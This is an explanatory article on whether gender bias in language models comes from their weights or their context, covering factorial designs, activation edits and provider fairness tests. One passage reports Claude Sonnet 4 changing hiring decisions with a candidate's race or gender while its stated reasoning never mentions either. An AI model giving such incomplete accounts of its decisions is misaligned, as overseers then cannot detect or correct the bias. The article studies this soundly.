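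Asking the models for brief reasons before the decision reduced some of these gaps, but a stricter hiring rule widened them again. With Meta's text and a request for reasons, the gender gap was −0.2 percentage points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, +1.0 in Gemini and +3.8 in GPT-4o, where positive numbers favour women. When the researchers also told the models to accept only the top tenth of candidates, the gaps rose to +3.3, +7.8 and +7.8 points, and GPT-4o selected 24 percent of the women and 16 percent of the men. Under one of the four instructions, Gemini's gap reached 14 points.

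Part of the increase may come from the models accepting fewer candidates. Mistral accepted about 87 percent in the simple test but only 40 percent with Meta's text. When a model accepts most candidates, the same preference produces a smaller gap in acceptance rates. Mistral's gender gap with Meta's text was about 0.28 in log-odds. A preference of that size would have produced a gap of about 3 points in the simple test, but Mistral showed no preference for women there. Lower acceptance therefore explains some of the 6.8 points but probably not all.

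It's less clear which words triggered the gap. Meta's text produced a similar gap without the diversity language, but that version still mentioned serving everyone and levelling the playing field. The instructions against bias may also have contributed. One was to check whether a job requirement might exclude protected groups unnecessarily, which could encourage the model to favour women. With that instruction, GPT-4o favoured women by 6.8 points even in the simple test, and Mistral by 11.3 points with Meta's text.

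With Meta's text and another instruction that explicitly prohibited discrimination in either direction, Mistral, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and GPT-4o still favoured women by about 4 to 6 points. An invitation to help women therefore can't be the whole explanation. A placebo, such as an equally long text about the company's office buildings, would help here too.

### Reasons that never mention gender

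A company may not be able to discover the cause of bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-4o for keywords, and also had GPT-4o review them. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender, even in conditions with significant gaps.

They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before it answers, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams on the stated grounds that her government experience was transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

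The stated reasons were incomplete, because chance wouldn't produce a 10-point gap in favour of one group. Some of the 63 decisions may still have changed by chance, and for those there was no influence of race or gender to mention. A company that relied on the stated reasons would have missed the gap.

### Moving the gender signal to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps in four open models by editing one component of the models' activations, the part that differs between texts about women and texts about men. This method differs from activation patching, which copies activations from another run.

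The researchers first ran the model on the decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues and averaged the activations for each gender at every layer. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each component of the difference by its standard deviation, and scaled the resulting vector to length one. This gave a direction u, along which activations for women and men tend to differ.

Next, they calculated how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b. While the model was reading a CV, they replaced every activation v with

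v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose the average position is 3 for texts about women and 1 for texts about men, so b is 2. The edit would move activations at 2.8 and 1.1 to 2 along u and leave the rest of each activation unchanged. The researchers applied the edit at every token and every layer, and did the same for race.

| Model, with Meta's text | Gender gap before the edit | Gender gap after the edit |
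|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +6.8 | +2.4 |

The edit also worked with a different employer, General Motors, combined with the top-tenth rule, reducing gender gaps of 1.6 to 3.5 points to at most one point in either direction. This is a demanding test because the researchers had found the directions in artificial scenarios and applied them to real CVs.

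All these averages are below 2.5 points, but some gaps under individual instructions are larger. With Meta's text, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. The edit also raised this model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67 percent and lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 3.7 points. The other models lost about one point or less on MMLU.

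### Would the edit also remove a bias that a prompt had ordered?

These results fit the explanation that the context triggered the gap and the weights carried it. But the edit shows only that the gap depended on gender information inside the model, not why the model used that information. A simplified formula makes the difference clear:

gap = k(θ, c) × (signal for a woman − signal for a man)

The signal is the position along the gender direction, and k measures how strongly the decision depends on that signal, given the weights θ and the context c. The edit makes the two signals equal, so the gap becomes zero for any k. The value of k could reflect a preference from post-training, the effect of Meta's text, or an instruction in the system prompt to favour women.

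A model that follows such an order has to recognise which candidates are women. If it does so through the same signal, the edit would also remove the bias the order causes. The edit would then work whether the bias came from training or from the prompt, so its success couldn't identify the source.

Karvonen and Marks didn't test their edit on a model whose system prompt tells it to prefer women, but a researcher could. If the edited model still favored women, it would have to be identifying them in a way that the edit doesn't reach, for example by combining several features of the text. If the edit removed the gap caused by Meta's text but not the one caused by the instruction, that would show that the two work differently inside the model.

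Meta's text contains no instruction to prefer women, and it affected Mistral far more than Gemma-2. Those two facts are the better evidence that the weights contribute. A researcher could learn more by shifting the gender signal than by neutralising it. Shifting it from the typical value for men to the typical value for women, with and without Meta's text, would show whether the text makes the decision depend more on gender. If the shift had the same effect both times, the text would more likely be strengthening the signal itself.

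## How can one experiment separate the model's share from the context's?

A company can separate the model's contribution to a gender gap from the context's by testing every combination of several models and several contexts, in what statisticians call a factorial design. Changing only the prompt shows the prompt's effect in one model, and changing only the model shows how models differ under one prompt. A factorial design also shows whether the prompt's effect depends on the model.

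### Building the design

The company chooses the models to test, including the one it uses and any it might switch to. It also chooses the contexts, such as a bare prompt, the full deployed context and one or two intermediate versions. Each model-context pair is a cell, and the company runs the same gender swap on the same CVs in every cell. With three models, four contexts and 300 CVs, this takes 3 × 4 × 300 × 2 = 7,200 calls. Adding one unchanged repeat and one placebo edit per CV in each cell, such as a different name of the same gender, doubles the total to 14,400.

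The experimenter should send the requests for all cells in random order, over the same days and with the same settings. Otherwise a difference between cells may come from the timing or the settings instead of the model or the context. Keita and colleagues ran Mistral at temperature 0 and their other four models at 0.5, so they don't treat Mistral's results as directly comparable with the others.

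The company then fits this formula to the scores, where × marks an interaction:

score = CV + model + context + model × context + gender + gender × model + gender × context + gender × model × context + noise

The terms for model, context and model × context don't measure bias. They only capture whether everyone's scores are higher or lower in some cells. The gender gap depends on the four terms that contain gender:

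| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Gender | The gap in the cell chosen as the starting point |
| Gender × model | How much the gap changes with another model |
| Gender × context | How much the gap changes with another context |
| Gender × model × context | How much the context's effect on the gap differs between models |

Keita and colleagues estimated the effect of context on the gap separately for each model. For each CV, they subtracted the gap under the regular recruiter role from the gap under the senior HR role, then averaged the differences. Comparing these averages between models gives an estimate of the last term in the table.

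*Machine individuality* (2026), which compares how models rate words, splits each rating into an overall average, a word effect, a model effect, a word × model interaction and noise. Separating the interaction from the noise requires the same model to rate the same word more than once. Likewise, a company that sends each version of a CV to a model only once can't tell the model's consistent reaction to that CV from random variation.

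### A worked example

In a made-up example, a company uses model A with a long system prompt and is considering model B. It tests each model with this deployed prompt and with a bare one. The gaps are in percentage points, in favour of women.

| | Bare prompt | Deployed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1 | 6 |
| **Model B** | 0 | 1 |

Take model B with the bare prompt as the starting point. Its gap is 0. Changing only the model adds 1 point, and changing only the prompt also adds 1 point. If these effects simply added up, model A with the deployed prompt would have a gap of 2 points. Its gap is 6, so the combination adds another 4:

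6 = 0 + 1 + 1 + 4

In the formula, gender is 0, gender × model is 1, gender × context is 1, and gender × model × context is 4.

A manager might now ask what percentage of the 6 points is the model's. At least four calculations are possible:

| Calculation | Model | Prompt | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from B with the bare prompt and add | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Start from A with the deployed prompt and remove | 83% | 83% | −67% |
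| Split the combination equally | 50% | 50% | – |
| Divide the variance between the four cells | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The arithmetic in all of these calculations is correct. The 4 points appear only when model A is used with the deployed prompt, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Any single percentage depends on the rule used to divide those points.

The company doesn't need such a rule to decide what to change. It needs to know the gap after each change:

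| Change | Remaining gap | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep model A, use the bare prompt | 1 | 5 |
| Keep the deployed prompt, use model B | 1 | 5 |
| Use model B and the bare prompt | 0 | 6 |

Either change alone removes 5 of the 6 points because it breaks up the combination. Adding the other change would remove only 1 more point, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper. A bare prompt may not be enough for the assistant to do its job, though, so the company would still have to find which part of the deployed prompt to remove.

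### Telling an interaction from a sum

A larger gap in the combination than in either part alone doesn't prove an interaction. If model A with the deployed prompt had a gap of 2 points, that would exceed both 1-point gaps but be exactly what we'd expect if the two effects add.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how often this mistake produces false findings. They studied pairs of identities, such as being a woman and being Muslim, instead of models and prompts. They built 150 artificial datasets in which each identity had its own effect but no two identities interacted. A common criterion flags a pair when its answers lie further from the average than those for either identity alone. It wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs in each dataset. Testing only for what remained after subtracting the two separate effects produced an average of 0.09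 false flags per dataset.

Rounding can create an interaction too. Suppose a model's underlying scores for a CV are 7.4 for the woman and 7.3 for the man, and both round to 7. A new prompt raises both by 0.15, to 7.55 and 7.45, which round to 8 and 7. The gap between the ratings grows from 0 to 1, although the prompt raised both underlying scores equally. Such jumps partly average out over many different CVs, but less so if the model gives most applicants the same rating. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers in their artificial data to a questionnaire scale, even their own method produced at least one false alarm in 20 percent of the datasets, against a target of 5 percent.

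A stricter prompt can widen the gap in percentage points without changing the preference in log-odds. A company that finds an interaction in percentage points should therefore check whether it also appears in log-odds.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a gap. The 4-point interaction in the example combines four separate gaps (6 − 1 − 1 + 0). If each gap has a standard error of 0.8 points, the interaction has a standard error of √(4 × 0.8²), or 1.6 points. An estimate of 4 points is then 2.5 standard errors from zero, but an estimate of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single gap would take about four times as many CVs per cell, though using the same CVs in every cell may reduce that number.

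### A cheaper sequence for a working team

A team that can't run the full design can start with the model it already uses. The team strips the context down to the CV, the question and the answer format, and measures the gap. It then adds one layer at a time, such as the system prompt, the company page or the retrieved documents, and measures the gap again each time. Finally, it runs the full context on another model.

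The order in which the team adds the layers affects the result. Suppose model A's rise from 1 to 6 points comes from adding a strict hiring rule and a page about the company to the bare prompt. Both additions widened gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

| Context | Gap |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 1 |
| Bare prompt and hiring rule | 1.5 |
| Bare prompt and company page | 3 |
| Bare prompt, hiring rule and company page | 6 |

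If the team adds the rule first, the rule appears to add 0.5 points and the page 4.5, so the team would attribute 90 percent of the 5-point increase to the page. If the team adds the page first, the page appears to add 2 points and the rule 3, so the team would attribute 60 percent to the rule.

A team that wants to know what to delete can avoid this problem by removing one layer at a time from the full context. Here, deleting the page would leave a gap of 1.5 points, and deleting the rule would leave a gap of 3. With four layers, testing every combination takes 16 contexts, while testing only the bare prompt, the full context, each layer alone and each layer missing takes 10.

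Averaging over both orders gives the page 3.25 points and the rule 1.75, which add up to the full 5. But neither average predicts the result of an actual change. The same caution applies to the shares Keita and colleagues report. They paired male and female names, titles and pronouns with male-coded and female-coded descriptive words in all four combinations. The name, title and pronouns made up roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap where their effect was detectable, and the descriptive words made up the rest. If each effect is an average over both versions of the other cue, any interaction between the cues is divided equally between them. The range also leaves out cases where the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect, so the typical share for those cues is probably lower.

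Analysts face a similar problem when they explain a gap by adding variables to a regression one at a time, because the share assigned to each variable can depend on the order. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, studied how a complaint's writing style affects the remedy that a model recommends. The study avoided the order problem with Gelbach's decomposition, which multiplies the difference between two groups on each variable by that variable's coefficient in a regression that includes all of them. GPT-4o-mini recommended remedies 0.032 higher, on a scale from 0 to 2, for complaints in college-educated writing styles. Vocabulary, grammar and politeness accounted for 0.014 of this, the organisation of the text for 0.010, and its factual content for 0.002. These are associations, so correcting the grammar might not remove its part of the gap.

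The last step of the sequence, running the full context on another model, shows what a change of model would achieve. In the example, model B's gap with the deployed prompt is 1 point, so the prompt isn't enough to produce a large gap in every model. The team now has three of the four cells, and the interaction still depends on the missing one. If x is model B's gap with the bare prompt, then

interaction = 6 − 1 − 1 + x = 4 + x

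The interaction is 4 points if x is 0. If model B favoured men by 4 points with the bare prompt, x would be −4, and the effects of model and prompt would add up with no interaction. The team can choose a fix without knowing x, but it can't claim an interaction until it has tested model B with the bare prompt.

### Sixteen prompts for insurance claims

Huang, Shamim and colleagues, in *Beyond the Binary*, applied a factorial design to gender bias in car insurance. They gave six models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, photographs and vehicle details from 1,388 claims and asked how much the insurer should pay, whether each claim was eligible and how severe the damage was. The claimant's gender was male, female, non-binary or not specified. The prompt included or omitted the claimant's name and, independently, a written account of the accident. Testing each model on every claim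 with all 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompt versions produced 133,248 evaluations.

When the prompt contained both the name and the account, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Across all the other conditions, the only significant difference between men and women was that GPT-4o awarded men $128 more on average when the prompt included the name but not the account. The other eight significant differences involved non-binary claimants or claims with no specified gender. For example, when given the name but not the account, GPT-4o awarded $288 more if the gender was "Not Specified" than if it was "Female".

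Huang and colleagues describe the bias as emerging from the interaction between a model and its prompt, but they acknowledge that direct tests of the interactions are still needed. They compared the genders within each condition and noted which conditions had significant gaps.

The reported p-value of 0.0094 implies a standard error of about $49 for the $128 gap. If the gap with the written account has the same standard error, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about $70. Even if GPT-4o showed no gap with the account, the difference tested would be $128, only 1.8 standard errors from zero. The study therefore gives weak evidence that the account changes how GPT-4o treats men and women.

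The effect of including the name is also hard to interpret, because each group had only one name. Every man was James, every woman was Mary, every non-binary claimant was Alex, and every claimant with no specified gender was Taylor. A gap that appears only when the name is included may therefore come from these particular names.

### Shares of variance

Researchers often summarise a factorial experiment by dividing its variance among the factors. They measure how far the result for each combination of model and context lies from the overall average, square these distances, and calculate how much of the total is due to the model, the context and their interaction. These shares depend on which models and prompts the researchers included, so they may not hold for language models in general.

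The slopes that Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) published in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* make this easy to demonstrate. They tested four models, now old, on 45 occupations with four tasks: filling in a missing pronoun, choosing between two complete sentences, completing a sentence, and suggesting first names. For each model and task, they calculated how closely the share of women in the answers followed the share of women in each occupation in the United States. A slope of 1 means that the two rise in step, and a slope of 0 means that they are unrelated. Döll and colleagues concluded that the prompting method mattered more than the model. Dividing the variance of their published slopes gives these shares:

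| Tasks included | Task | Model | Combination and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| Missing pronoun and sentence completion only | 18% | 62% | 20% |

Leaving out two tasks reverses the conclusion, even though every model's answers stay the same. The two remaining tasks have similar slopes, so the task explains little of the variance. A researcher could similarly increase the model's share by adding a very different model, or reduce it by removing one.

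The choice of models can also affect statistical significance. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) examines the gender of protagonists in text that models write in several languages. The models differed significantly in how evenly they divided protagonists between women and men when the analysis included all available outputs (p = 0.047), but not when it included only the nine models tested in every language (p = 0.398). Part of that change may come from having less data.

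### Seventy percent for demographics, 1.5 percent for the model

The model's share was much smaller in a study of simulated patients, only part of which concerns gender. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four models answer a depression questionnaire as patients from 120 groups, covering every combination of five racial categories, four gender identities (cisgender and transgender women and men), three income levels and two relationship statuses. These four characteristics accounted for 70.3 percent of the variance in average scores, the choice of model for 1.5 percent, and interactions between the model and the characteristics for about 23 percent.

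The 70.3 percent covers all four characteristics, not gender alone. It also doesn't measure bias. The models were supposed to give different answers, because the system prompt told them to base their answers on how likely the symptoms were for each demographic group. Some of the differences were also realistic. Cisgender women scored 0.84 points higher than cisgender men on the 24-point scale, close to the 0.94-point difference in a national health survey.

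The 1.5 percent reflects only how much the models' overall averages differed, not how much the effect of gender varied between models. All four models gave transgender patients higher depression scores than cisgender ones, but the difference ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash. In a factorial design, that variation is part of the interaction between gender and model.

Leaving interactions out of the fit can reverse a conclusion. Keough also tested whether the characteristics interact, for example whether the effect of gender identity depends on income. These interactions accounted for 1.31 percent of the variance, spread over 35 terms, or about 0.037 percent each. The test compares this 0.037 percent with the unexplained variance per degree of freedom. The degrees of freedom here are roughly the number of independent data points left over after the fit.

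When the fit included the model's interactions, about 3.5 percent of the variance remained unexplained over 401 degrees of freedom, or 0.009 percent each. The ratio was 4.24, which is strong evidence that the characteristics interact. Leaving out the model's interactions added their 23 percent to the unexplained variance and lowered the ratio to 0.60, which is no evidence that the characteristics interact. A hiring test that pools several models without a gender × model term could miss an effect of the prompt in the same way.

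Keough presented each patient both as a clinician's notes and as a self-description, but the statistical fit has no term for this difference, so it can't estimate the context's share. Depression scores were 0.32 points higher on average with the clinician's notes. The difference was 0.74 points in DeepSeek-V3 and undetectable in GPT-4o-mini. Keough collected the two sets of answers twelve days apart and asked for answers of different lengths, so the presentation may not be the only cause.

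### Large effects behind a small share

A factor can explain very little of the variance and still affect individual models a great deal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, which are programs that manage how a model works through a task. Across 60,112 evaluations, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5 percent of the variance and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent.

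One scaffold split each question into parts, sent them to separate calls and combined the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average effect on these two models is only 1 point. The study doesn't measure gender gaps, but a system prompt that pushed one model towards women and another towards men would also have a small average effect. A company should therefore check the result for its own model before relying on an average across models.

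Priest's variance shares come from a different kind of experiment, which varied only the context. Two language models rewrote 1,000 complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, meant to suggest the writer's age, location, education and social status, but not gender. Jev, one of the decision models that Havinga tested, then gave the probability that each complaint deserved money. The variation between versions of the same complaint divided as follows:

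| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| Combination of complaint, style and rewriting model | 39% |
| Order of the options and noise | 12% |
| Style effects that appeared with both rewriting models | 1.6% |

Jev was the only decision model in this analysis, so none of these shares measures the effect of changing the decision model's weights. The 47 percent is due to the models that prepared the text, so it counts as part of the context's share.

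Priest needed the second rewriting model to separate the 39 percent from the effect of style. With only one rewriting model, the 47 percent would have disappeared, and style would have appeared to account for about (1.6 + 39) / (1.6 + 39 + 12), or 77 percent, of the variation.

The 1.6 percent also gives little information about whether the differences consistently favour one group. Variance adds up squared distances, so a small preference that always favours the same group can produce the same variance as small changes that cancel out. With both rewriting models, writers whose style suggested that they were older, college-educated or of higher status received slightly better remedies, although the differences in how often writers received money were all below 0.5 percentage points.

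### How easily context moves an answer

Instead of dividing a gap between the model and the context, researchers can measure how strongly context affects a model's answer to a particular question. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores for this. The persuasion score of a context c, for a question q, compares the probabilities of the possible answers a with and without knowledge of which context the model read:

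persuasion = sum over all answers of p(a | c, q) × ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts. A score of zero means that the choice of context does not affect the answer.

Suppose two equally common contexts make the probability of "yes" 90 percent and 10 percent, so the average is 50 percent. Each context then has a persuasion score of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so the susceptibility score is also 0.37.

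Du and colleagues describe susceptibility as how far context can move a model from its original answer. But in their formula, p(a | q) is an average over the contexts, not the model's answer without context. If both contexts made "yes" 90 percent likely, the susceptibility score would be zero, even if the model would say "yes" only half the time without them. The score therefore depends on which contexts are included, as variance shares do.

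In their main experiments, Du and colleagues asked 122 kinds of question about real and invented people, places and other subjects. With Pythia-6.9b, an open base model, real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 kinds when the question was open-ended and for 61 when it required a yes or no. This supports the idea that context has less influence where the model has learned more in training, but the correlation between a subject's susceptibility and how often it appeared in the training text alongside the right answer was weak, at −0.23.

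They also ran a small experiment on gender with the same model. They had it complete neutral sentences, such as one about how a person spends most of their time, using 20 common names for each gender, such as Mary and James. They placed a stereotype before each sentence, drawn from 20 about women and 20 about men, such as that men are not good at multitasking. They then repeated the test with the genders in the stereotypes swapped.

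Susceptibility differed significantly between men's and women's names in all four sets of contexts. For men's names, it was lowest when the contexts contained the usual stereotypes about men and highest when they applied stereotypes about women to men. For women's names, it was similar whether the contexts contained the usual stereotypes about women or applied stereotypes about men to women. Du and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain more stereotypes about men, so that the model's answers about men already reflect them and repeating them in the context changes little.

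That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. For this experiment, the researchers didn't count how often the stereotypes appear in the training text, and the two sets of stereotypes make different claims. Being told that men are bad at multitasking may be less relevant to the test sentences than being told that all men love shopping. GPT-4 wrote the stereotypes and the sentences, and only one model completed them. Repeating the test with models trained on different text would show whether the pattern depends on the training data.

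Susceptibility scores can't replace the gender terms in a factorial design either, because they have no direction. A prompt could raise the woman's chance of an interview and lower the man's, yet produce equal scores for both. The company can keep the direction by measuring the change in log-odds for each version of a CV:

change in gap = change for the woman's version − change for the man's version

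If the deployed prompt raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men, the gap moves by 0.4 in favour of women. Running the same calculation on another model shows whether the prompt has the same effect on that model.

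## What can be tested when the system prompt is hidden?

A factorial experiment requires control over both the model and its context, which few people have. What testers can learn about the source of a gap therefore depends on how much they control.

| Tester | What the tester can change | What the tests can show |
|---|---|---|
| User | Messages, stored name, memory and profile | Whether the product treats women and men differently, and whether the user's stored text matters |
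| Deploying company | Its own system prompt, documents and memory, and which model it buys | Whether its own text changes the gap |
| Provider | Everything, including the hidden system message and the weights | Whether the hidden message or a stage of training changes the gap |

The company with the hiring assistant can still test its own prompt by deleting parts of it, as long as the provider doesn't change anything between runs. But if the gap remains with a bare prompt, the company can't attribute it to the weights, because the provider's hidden message may still be there. Switching providers doesn't isolate the cause, since it changes both the weights and the hidden message. The company can avoid this problem by downloading a model and running it on its own servers, where it can see all the text the model receives.

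### OpenAI's replay of real chats

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test by a provider. OpenAI released the paper in October 2024 and revised it in March 2025. First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Hiring tests measure third-person fairness, since the applicant isn't talking to the model. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats, either from its memory or from "custom instructions", a user-written profile.

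The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus users had sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. They sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice, and had six models answer them again with different names stored for the user. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to reply differently.

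GPT-4o then compared the answers given under a woman's name and a man's name, without being told which was which. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would have to go to the woman. When the researchers had earlier revealed who got which answer, GPT-4o called nearly every difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the labels.

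Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One user asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name is. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get the education projects and the man the engineering ones, and in another quarter it will be the reverse. The researchers therefore measured

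net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

which is zero in this example. ChatGPT's real answers to that request did depend on the name. With one of the names Ashley and Anthony, it split almost evenly between the two meanings, and with the other it chose the same meaning 95 percent of the time. When the researchers changed "5 simple projects" to "some simple projects", the difference disappeared.

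Across a random sample of chats, the net rate was below 0.1 percent for every model. Rates were highest for stories, at above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1 percent for the others. Across the tasks, reversed stereotypes in GPT-4o mini were only about a tenth as common as stereotypes in the usual direction, so its gap isn't just noise. GPT-4o mini's answers to women and men did not differ significantly in quality.

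The researchers also asked people to rate 50 pairs of answers to public prompts. The average human rating correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for gender, and the two agreed on the direction in 90.3 percent of cases. Models from other companies did no better as raters. However, the researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the whole range from strong stereotypes to strong reversals, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The check shows that GPT-4o recognises clear cases, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o can accurately measure a rate of one in a thousand.

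### Changing the weights, and changing where the name is stored

A provider can run the same test on an unfinished model. Eloundou and colleagues compared four final models with their earlier versions. The earlier versions had been trained on example answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. For each model, they fitted a line through the results on 19 of their tasks. The line's slope gives the final model's stereotype rate as a share of the earlier version's.

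| Model | Rate after reinforcement learning, as a share of the rate before |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% |

The prompts stayed the same while the weights changed, so this is good evidence that the later stages of training reduced the bias. The researchers acknowledge that other measures taken after training on the example answers may have contributed. The earlier versions weren't base models, so the comparison can't show whether the stereotypes came from web text or from the example answers.

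Part of the fall may also come from the final models giving everyone more similar answers. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for Melissa and one about chromosomes for Anthony. The final version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A model that has learned to treat the question as division has less opportunity to stereotype, even if it still associates Melissa with infants. Melissa gets a better answer either way, but the association might reappear in a task with no single right answer, such as writing a story.

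The same study also changed the context while keeping the weights fixed. In GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about 2.15 times as high when the name was in memory as when it was in the custom instructions (95 percent interval 1.98 to 2.32). The tasks with the highest rates were mostly the same in both cases. The difference in rates may come from the system message that introduces the custom instructions, which tells the model that the profile "is not relevant to 99% of requests" and to acknowledge it only when a request is directly related. But the two mechanisms may differ in other ways, so only a test that changes that message alone could show whether its wording is responsible.

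OpenAI could therefore run the factorial design on its own product, testing both ways of storing the name, memory and custom instructions, before and after reinforcement learning. The published comparison used memory for three of the models and custom instructions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than the memory feature, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning reduced the effect of one mechanism more than the other.

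Name swaps also miss other differences between users. Women and men may write differently or ask about different things, but the replay leaves each message unchanged. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that information besides names probably affects the answers. The study covered only English text and two genders.

### What system cards report about gender

Providers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes their safety tests. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes a shorter version of the fairness test. The user opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model returns the greeting, and the user then asks for something like a fairytale. GPT-4o again rates the differences between the answers given to users with women's names and those with men's names.

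This test has over 600 prompts, which OpenAI picked because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI estimates that they are about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the score by ten. That factor may not suit a newer model. If GPT-5.6 were just as biased as GPT-4o mini but on different prompts, it would get a better score. The scores also aren't comparable with those of the 2024 study, because the name is now in the user's message instead of in memory.

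The card's description of the test doesn't mention a system prompt, so readers can't tell whether the scores apply to ChatGPT as people use it or to the model with little in its context besides the test prompt.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people in short texts. BBQ doesn't test hiring or whether Claude gives a user called Ashley different advice from a user called Brian.

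Elsewhere, the card reports that the model did better on harmful requests on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, because the system prompt there included safety instructions. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports weaknesses in conversations about suicide and in child safety. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with them, and Anthropic planned to address them in training later. In both cases, a company using the same weights without that prompt would have got different behaviour. Neither result concerns gender, but a gender gap could also depend on the system prompt.

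### Comparing a product with its developer interface

Outsiders can check whether gender bias differs between the consumer product and the developer interface (API), which lets programs send requests to the model, by running the same paired test in both. If the gap between male and female applicants is 3 points in the product and 1 point through the API, the applicants can't explain the 2-point difference, because they are the same in both tests. The hidden system prompt might explain it, but so might other differences between the product and the API.

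| Possible difference | How to check or reduce it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Request a dated version through the API, and run both tests on the same days |
| Memory and profile | Use a new account with memory turned off |
| Tools, such as web search | Turn them off where the product allows it |
| Settings, such as temperature or reasoning effort | Try several values through the API to see whether the gap changes |
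| Routing to another model | Look for notices that another model answered, and exclude those cases |

Routing is the hardest of these to notice. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry. A request to rate an accountant's CV probably wouldn't trigger that screening, but one about a virologist might. If so, the tester would be measuring a different model's gender gap without knowing it.

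A published system prompt helps to narrow the possibilities. The tester can add it to the API request, which gives a third set-up between the other two. In a made-up example, ignoring chance:

| Set-up | Gap in favour of women |
|---|---|
| API without a system prompt | 1 point |
| API with the published system prompt | 2.5 points |
| Consumer product | 3 points |

The first two rows differ only in the prompt, so the prompt adds 1.5 points. The remaining 0.5 points come from the version, memory, tools, settings, routing or any text the provider didn't publish. The tester could also delete sentences from the published prompt one at a time, as a company deploying a model can do with its own prompt.

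A copied system prompt has to match the original exactly, because models can react to changes that people would consider trivial. Eloundou and colleagues therefore kept a missing space after a full stop when they printed the system messages from their experiments, since ChatGPT's real message had the same mistake. Anyone can use these messages to repeat the test with custom instructions through the API, but OpenAI said the API couldn't fully reproduce the memory test. Even when a provider publishes its prompts, outsiders may be able to test only the custom-instructions condition, which is the milder of the two.

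If the product and the API show similar gaps, the product's system prompt is less likely to be the main cause, and a team should look first at what the two set-ups share, which includes the weights. The hidden prompt could still have an effect, because it might widen the gap while another setting narrows it.

### Asking the chatbot about its own bias

People who can't see the system prompt often ask the chatbot whether it is biased, or why it suggested a lower salary for a woman. The reply is weak evidence of whether the bias comes from the weights or the context, because the model generates the reply from both, and the context now includes the question about bias.

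The chatbot also lacks the evidence to tell whether gender affected its answer, or why. Detecting a gender gap requires comparing two conversations, and a model that has rated a CV under the name Emily doesn't have its rating of the same CV under the name Ryan. It also can't read its weights or look up which training documents shaped an answer. It can offer a plausible explanation, such as that its training text contained stereotypes, but it could have learned that explanation from articles about AI and would then give it whether or not it applied to Emily's rating.

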